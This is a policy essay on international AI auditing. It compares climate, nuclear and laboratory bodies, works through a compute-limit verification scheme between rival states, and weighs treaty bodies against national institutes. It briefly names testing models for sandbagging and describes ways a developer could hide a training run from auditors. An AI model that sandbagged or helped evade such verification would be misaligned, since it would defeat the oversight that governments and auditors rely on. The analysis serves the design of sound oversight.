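The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Zürich, has tried to define what every AI audit should include. A panel of academics and other experts deliberated for nine months to produce its Global Framework for AI Audits. IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the framework's four main features. Auditors must be independent and qualified, and they must have full access to models, data and information about risks. They must also take account of conditions in different parts of the world and publish their findings and recommendations.

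IPIE's framework would extend audits beyond model safety to the whole supply chain, from the mining of rare earths in Africa to the development of models in Asia. Few auditors could do all of this, since checking working conditions in a mine and testing a model for sandbagging take different skills. A regulator could divide the work among several teams, but would need to say which was responsible for the overall judgement.

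IPIE's framework is intended for voluntary use by governments, companies and researchers, and it does not give auditors the right to enter a company. The demand for "full access" is therefore a standard for judging completed audits, and none of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI would meet it.

### The climate panel

Proposals for international AI bodies usually borrow from older ones. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) compared several models, including a scientific commission like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a standards and monitoring body with features of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and a joint research project like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Some of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, companies that such bodies would oversee, though they discussed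 each model's weaknesses at length.

Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assess published research, and representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. After approving a text, governments find it hard to reject. But a full assessment cycle takes five to seven years, and critics accuse the panel of softening its predictions to reach agreement.

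In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues recommended splitting the scientific assessment of AI between two bodies. The UN would produce a broad report every few years with governments deeply involved, as they are in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A separate body of independent scientists would report every year on the risks of advanced AI. They warned that a UN report written only by scientists might say less about risk and fail to win governments' support.

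The UN did roughly what they advised against, by creating a panel of scientists that reports annually without needing governments to approve its findings. Britain continued to sponsor the Safety Report alongside it. The UN panel's first report covered catastrophic risk at length, so the feared dilution has not happened so far. The worry about political support looks better founded, given the American vote, but the US government objected on grounds of sovereignty and might have objected more to a report it had to negotiate.

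Neither version of the climate model would work for an audit. If governments had to approve each line, the country whose company had failed could block the finding. Climate scientists can draw on temperature records from thousands of stations that no single company owns, whereas an AI developer holds most of the evidence about its own models. A university auditor would need a way to use confidential or classified data, which Pouget and colleagues noted the first Safety Report lacked.

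### The nuclear agency

The IAEA comes closer to auditing because its inspectors check what states declare. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections to confirm that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors count and measure the material, install cameras and seals, and wipe surfaces with cloths to collect tiny particles. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, many states accepted stronger inspections that let inspectors also look for undeclared work.

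Outside scientists analyze samples for the IAEA but do not run its inspections. The agency sends many of its particle samples to a network of laboratories in its member states, including one at the University of Western Australia. It labels the samples with codes, so the analysts do not know which country each sample came from. Academic institutes could do similar work on AI. An inspection body might collect test results or fragments of training records, remove the company's name and send them to several universities for scoring. Blind scoring would reduce the bias that Moore and colleagues found in auditors who knew their client.

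The comparison fails in several other ways. Enriching uranium takes specialised plants and leaves physical traces, but anyone who steals a trained model can copy it in minutes. The chips used to train the largest models are easier to count than software, although their owners also use them for ordinary business. Nuclear states offered help with civilian nuclear power in return for inspections, but Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what would persuade states to join an AI regime. A treaty also does not guarantee permanent access. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty soon afterwards.

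### The shared laboratory

CERN belongs to its member governments, which pay for machines that none of them would build alone, and it publishes its results. Ho and colleagues imagined a similar AI Safety Project, with leading researchers, large computers and access to advanced models. They feared that companies would not supply the models, and that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies where they might do more good. In *Responsible AI Governance*, Kiden, Stahl and colleagues (2024) preferred a distributed version based on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which has sites in several countries.

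Either kind of laboratory could develop tests, keep questions secret from developers and train auditors from countries that have no frontier companies. It could also keep a permanent staff, which a university department can seldom do. But it could test only what developers gave it, so it would need a separate right of access. It would also be exposed to politics. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024, which affected hundreds of scientists. A shared AI laboratory might lose its Chinese or American staff in a crisis, when both governments would most need a trusted measurement.

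### A limit agreed between two rival states

Suppose two rival states agree that no developer in either country will use more than 10^27 computing operations to train a single model. They ask a consortium of universities to confirm that a developer in one of them, the host state, has kept to the limit. The arrangement might work as follows:

1. The states define the limit. They decide how to count a model that the developer trains in several stages, or builds from an older one, since a developer could otherwise divide one large run into two small ones.
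2. They choose the consortium. Each state proposes universities and can reject some of the other's choices, and scientists from third countries lead the team. Argentina and Brazil have used mixed inspections since 1991, with Argentine inspectors visiting Brazilian nuclear sites and Brazilians visiting Argentine ones.
3. Both states pay five years' costs in advance, into an account that neither can freeze. The developer pays the consortium nothing, and the universities disclose any other money they receive from it.
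4. The host state passes a law that gives the auditors access. They can count chips, read electricity and computing records, interview staff, visit undeclared sites at short notice and rerun randomly chosen parts of the training to check that the records are genuine.
5. The auditors work at the developer's premises on equipment that both states have examined. The rival state receives only a verdict, the share of computing time the auditors could account for, and a list of refusals. Cryptographic methods could help to show that nobody altered the records.
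6. Both governments receive the report on the same day and have 30 days to object. A second team then repeats a random sample of the measurements. If the governments still disagree, they take the matter to a joint commission, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their arms treaties of 1972.

The consortium could report that it found compliance with the limit, that it found a breach, or that it could not tell. The third option is essential because, without it, a developer that refused to open one building could demand a clean report on the grounds that the auditors had found nothing wrong. The governments, not the consortium, would decide how to respond to a breach.

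A calculation shows how complete the records would have to be. Assume that one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In a year of about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, it performs about 1.26 × 10^22. A developer would therefore need

10^27 ÷ (1.26 × 10^22) ≈ 79,000 chips

running for a year to reach the limit. If it owns 100,000 chips, the auditors can leave a tenth of the computing time unexplained and still rule out a hidden run of that size within the year. If it owns a million, a tenth is 100,000 chips, which is more than enough to hide one. The auditors would then have to account for over 92% of the time. They would also have to add up the unexplained time from year to year, because about 40,000 chips could reach the limit in two years.

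This assumes that the auditors know about all the chips, which is why they need to visit undeclared sites. The limit would also become less effective over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, in two years a developer could obey the limit and still train a model that would take 10^28 operations to train today. The states would have to lower the limit regularly or add tests of what the models can do.

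Academics have done something like this once before. In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Seismologists from American universities helped run them. They gathered evidence that outsiders could detect even small underground tests, a disputed point in test-ban negotiations. The Soviet government had stopped testing at the time. When it resumed in 1987, it had the scientists switch off the sensors during its tests.

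The seismologists could learn a great deal about a weapons test without seeing any secrets, because an explosion shakes the ground far beyond the test site. AI auditors lack this advantage. They can spot a large data centre by satellite and get some idea of its size from its power supply, but they cannot tell from either whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

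### Where such an audit would fail today

The consortium's first obstacle would be the lack of a legal right to enter. No state requires its AI developers to admit auditors acting for a rival state. Kiden and colleagues add that trade agreements increasingly forbid governments from demanding source code, which narrows their power to audit AI. Some of these agreements make an exception for investigations by regulators and courts. A consortium with foreign members would probably not qualify unless the host state appointed it as part of an official inquiry.

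Export controls can also disrupt joint testing. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even in an office in California. The government can also change the rules without warning. Tucker and colleagues recount that its order against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable lasted 18 days before officials reversed it at their own discretion. Auditors halfway through testing either model would have had to stop. China's restrictions on exporting important data could have the same effect on audits of Chinese models.

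Researchers' nationality would cause trouble even if both governments signed the necessary licences. The host state might refuse visas or suspect the visitors of spying. That suspicion would sometimes be reasonable, since China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and organisations to assist its intelligence work. American academics with Chinese ties also have reason to be nervous, because a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022 prosecuted several of them, and some of the cases failed. The agreement would need to give auditors immunity for work within their mandate, much as arms treaties do for inspectors.

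Finally, a developer might hide a model from the consortium by training it in a military data centre. The resolution that created the UN panel excludes military AI, and an agreement with the same exclusion would leave an obvious place to hide a large training run. Governments would be very reluctant to open military sites to foreign academics. They might let inspectors with security clearances count the chips, but the rival state would then have to trust those inspectors.

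Despite these problems, two governments could rehearse an audit by asking a mixed team to reconstruct the training of an old model with no remaining commercial or military value, while one side secretly alters some of the records. Before either had to rely on a real audit, both governments would learn how much cheating the auditors could detect.

### A treaty body or national institutes

Supporters of a treaty argue that only a binding agreement can give inspectors rights that survive a change of government or an unfavourable finding. Ho and colleagues suggested an organisation that would set standards, help states to apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, later described six largely independent methods of monitoring, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection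 for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually use several at once, so that evading one would not be enough to hide a violation. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined attacker.

Many developing countries also want common rules. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China at the vote on the UN panel, called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that give such countries a fair part in governing AI, according to the United Nations. A treaty could give them a say over systems they use but cannot inspect, while a network of national institutes offers much less to a country without an institute.

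The objections to a treaty body are mainly practical. Negotiations could take years, and the technology would change in the meantime. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they thought the great powers might share an interest in safety. The American vote makes agreement look even less likely. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) judges that many discussions of AI and international security have remained exploratory.

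Supporters of national institutes want each country to test its own developers and accept other countries' findings if the tests followed agreed methods. This approach has worked for chemicals. Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's safety data when laboratories follow common test guidelines and good laboratory practice. Governments monitor the laboratories and check one another's monitoring. Companies therefore do not have to repeat the same test in every country.

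Computer security provides a less encouraging precedent. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about 30 countries recognise one another's certificates for secure products. In 2014 they lowered the highest level of assurance they generally recognise from the fourth of seven to the second, except for products tested against jointly written requirements. Friendly governments were thus much less willing to rely on one another for demanding checks than for routine ones. Rivals would presumably trust each other even less, particularly over a model that might help to attack their own networks.

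Recognition also leaves a country's institute judging companies that its own government wants to succeed. A middle course would be for an international body to audit the national institutes. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed a body that certifies countries according to how well they regulate AI. States could then refuse to import AI products from countries without a certificate. The model is civil aviation, where a UN agency checks governments' safety oversight and leaves governments to inspect individual airlines. National institutes would keep their companies' secrets, while foreign reviewers would examine how thoroughly the institutes worked.

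Universities would fit into this system more easily than into a treaty inspectorate. They could send every institute the same model with a few planted faults and see which institutes found them, much as medical laboratories receive test samples with known contents. They would need no access to trade secrets, and a Chinese and an American university could prepare the test models together. For routine tests on released models, this could begin with existing institutes. Confirming a limit on computing would still require rights of entry that only governments can grant. Without those rights, mutual recognition would not give the rival state enough assurance.
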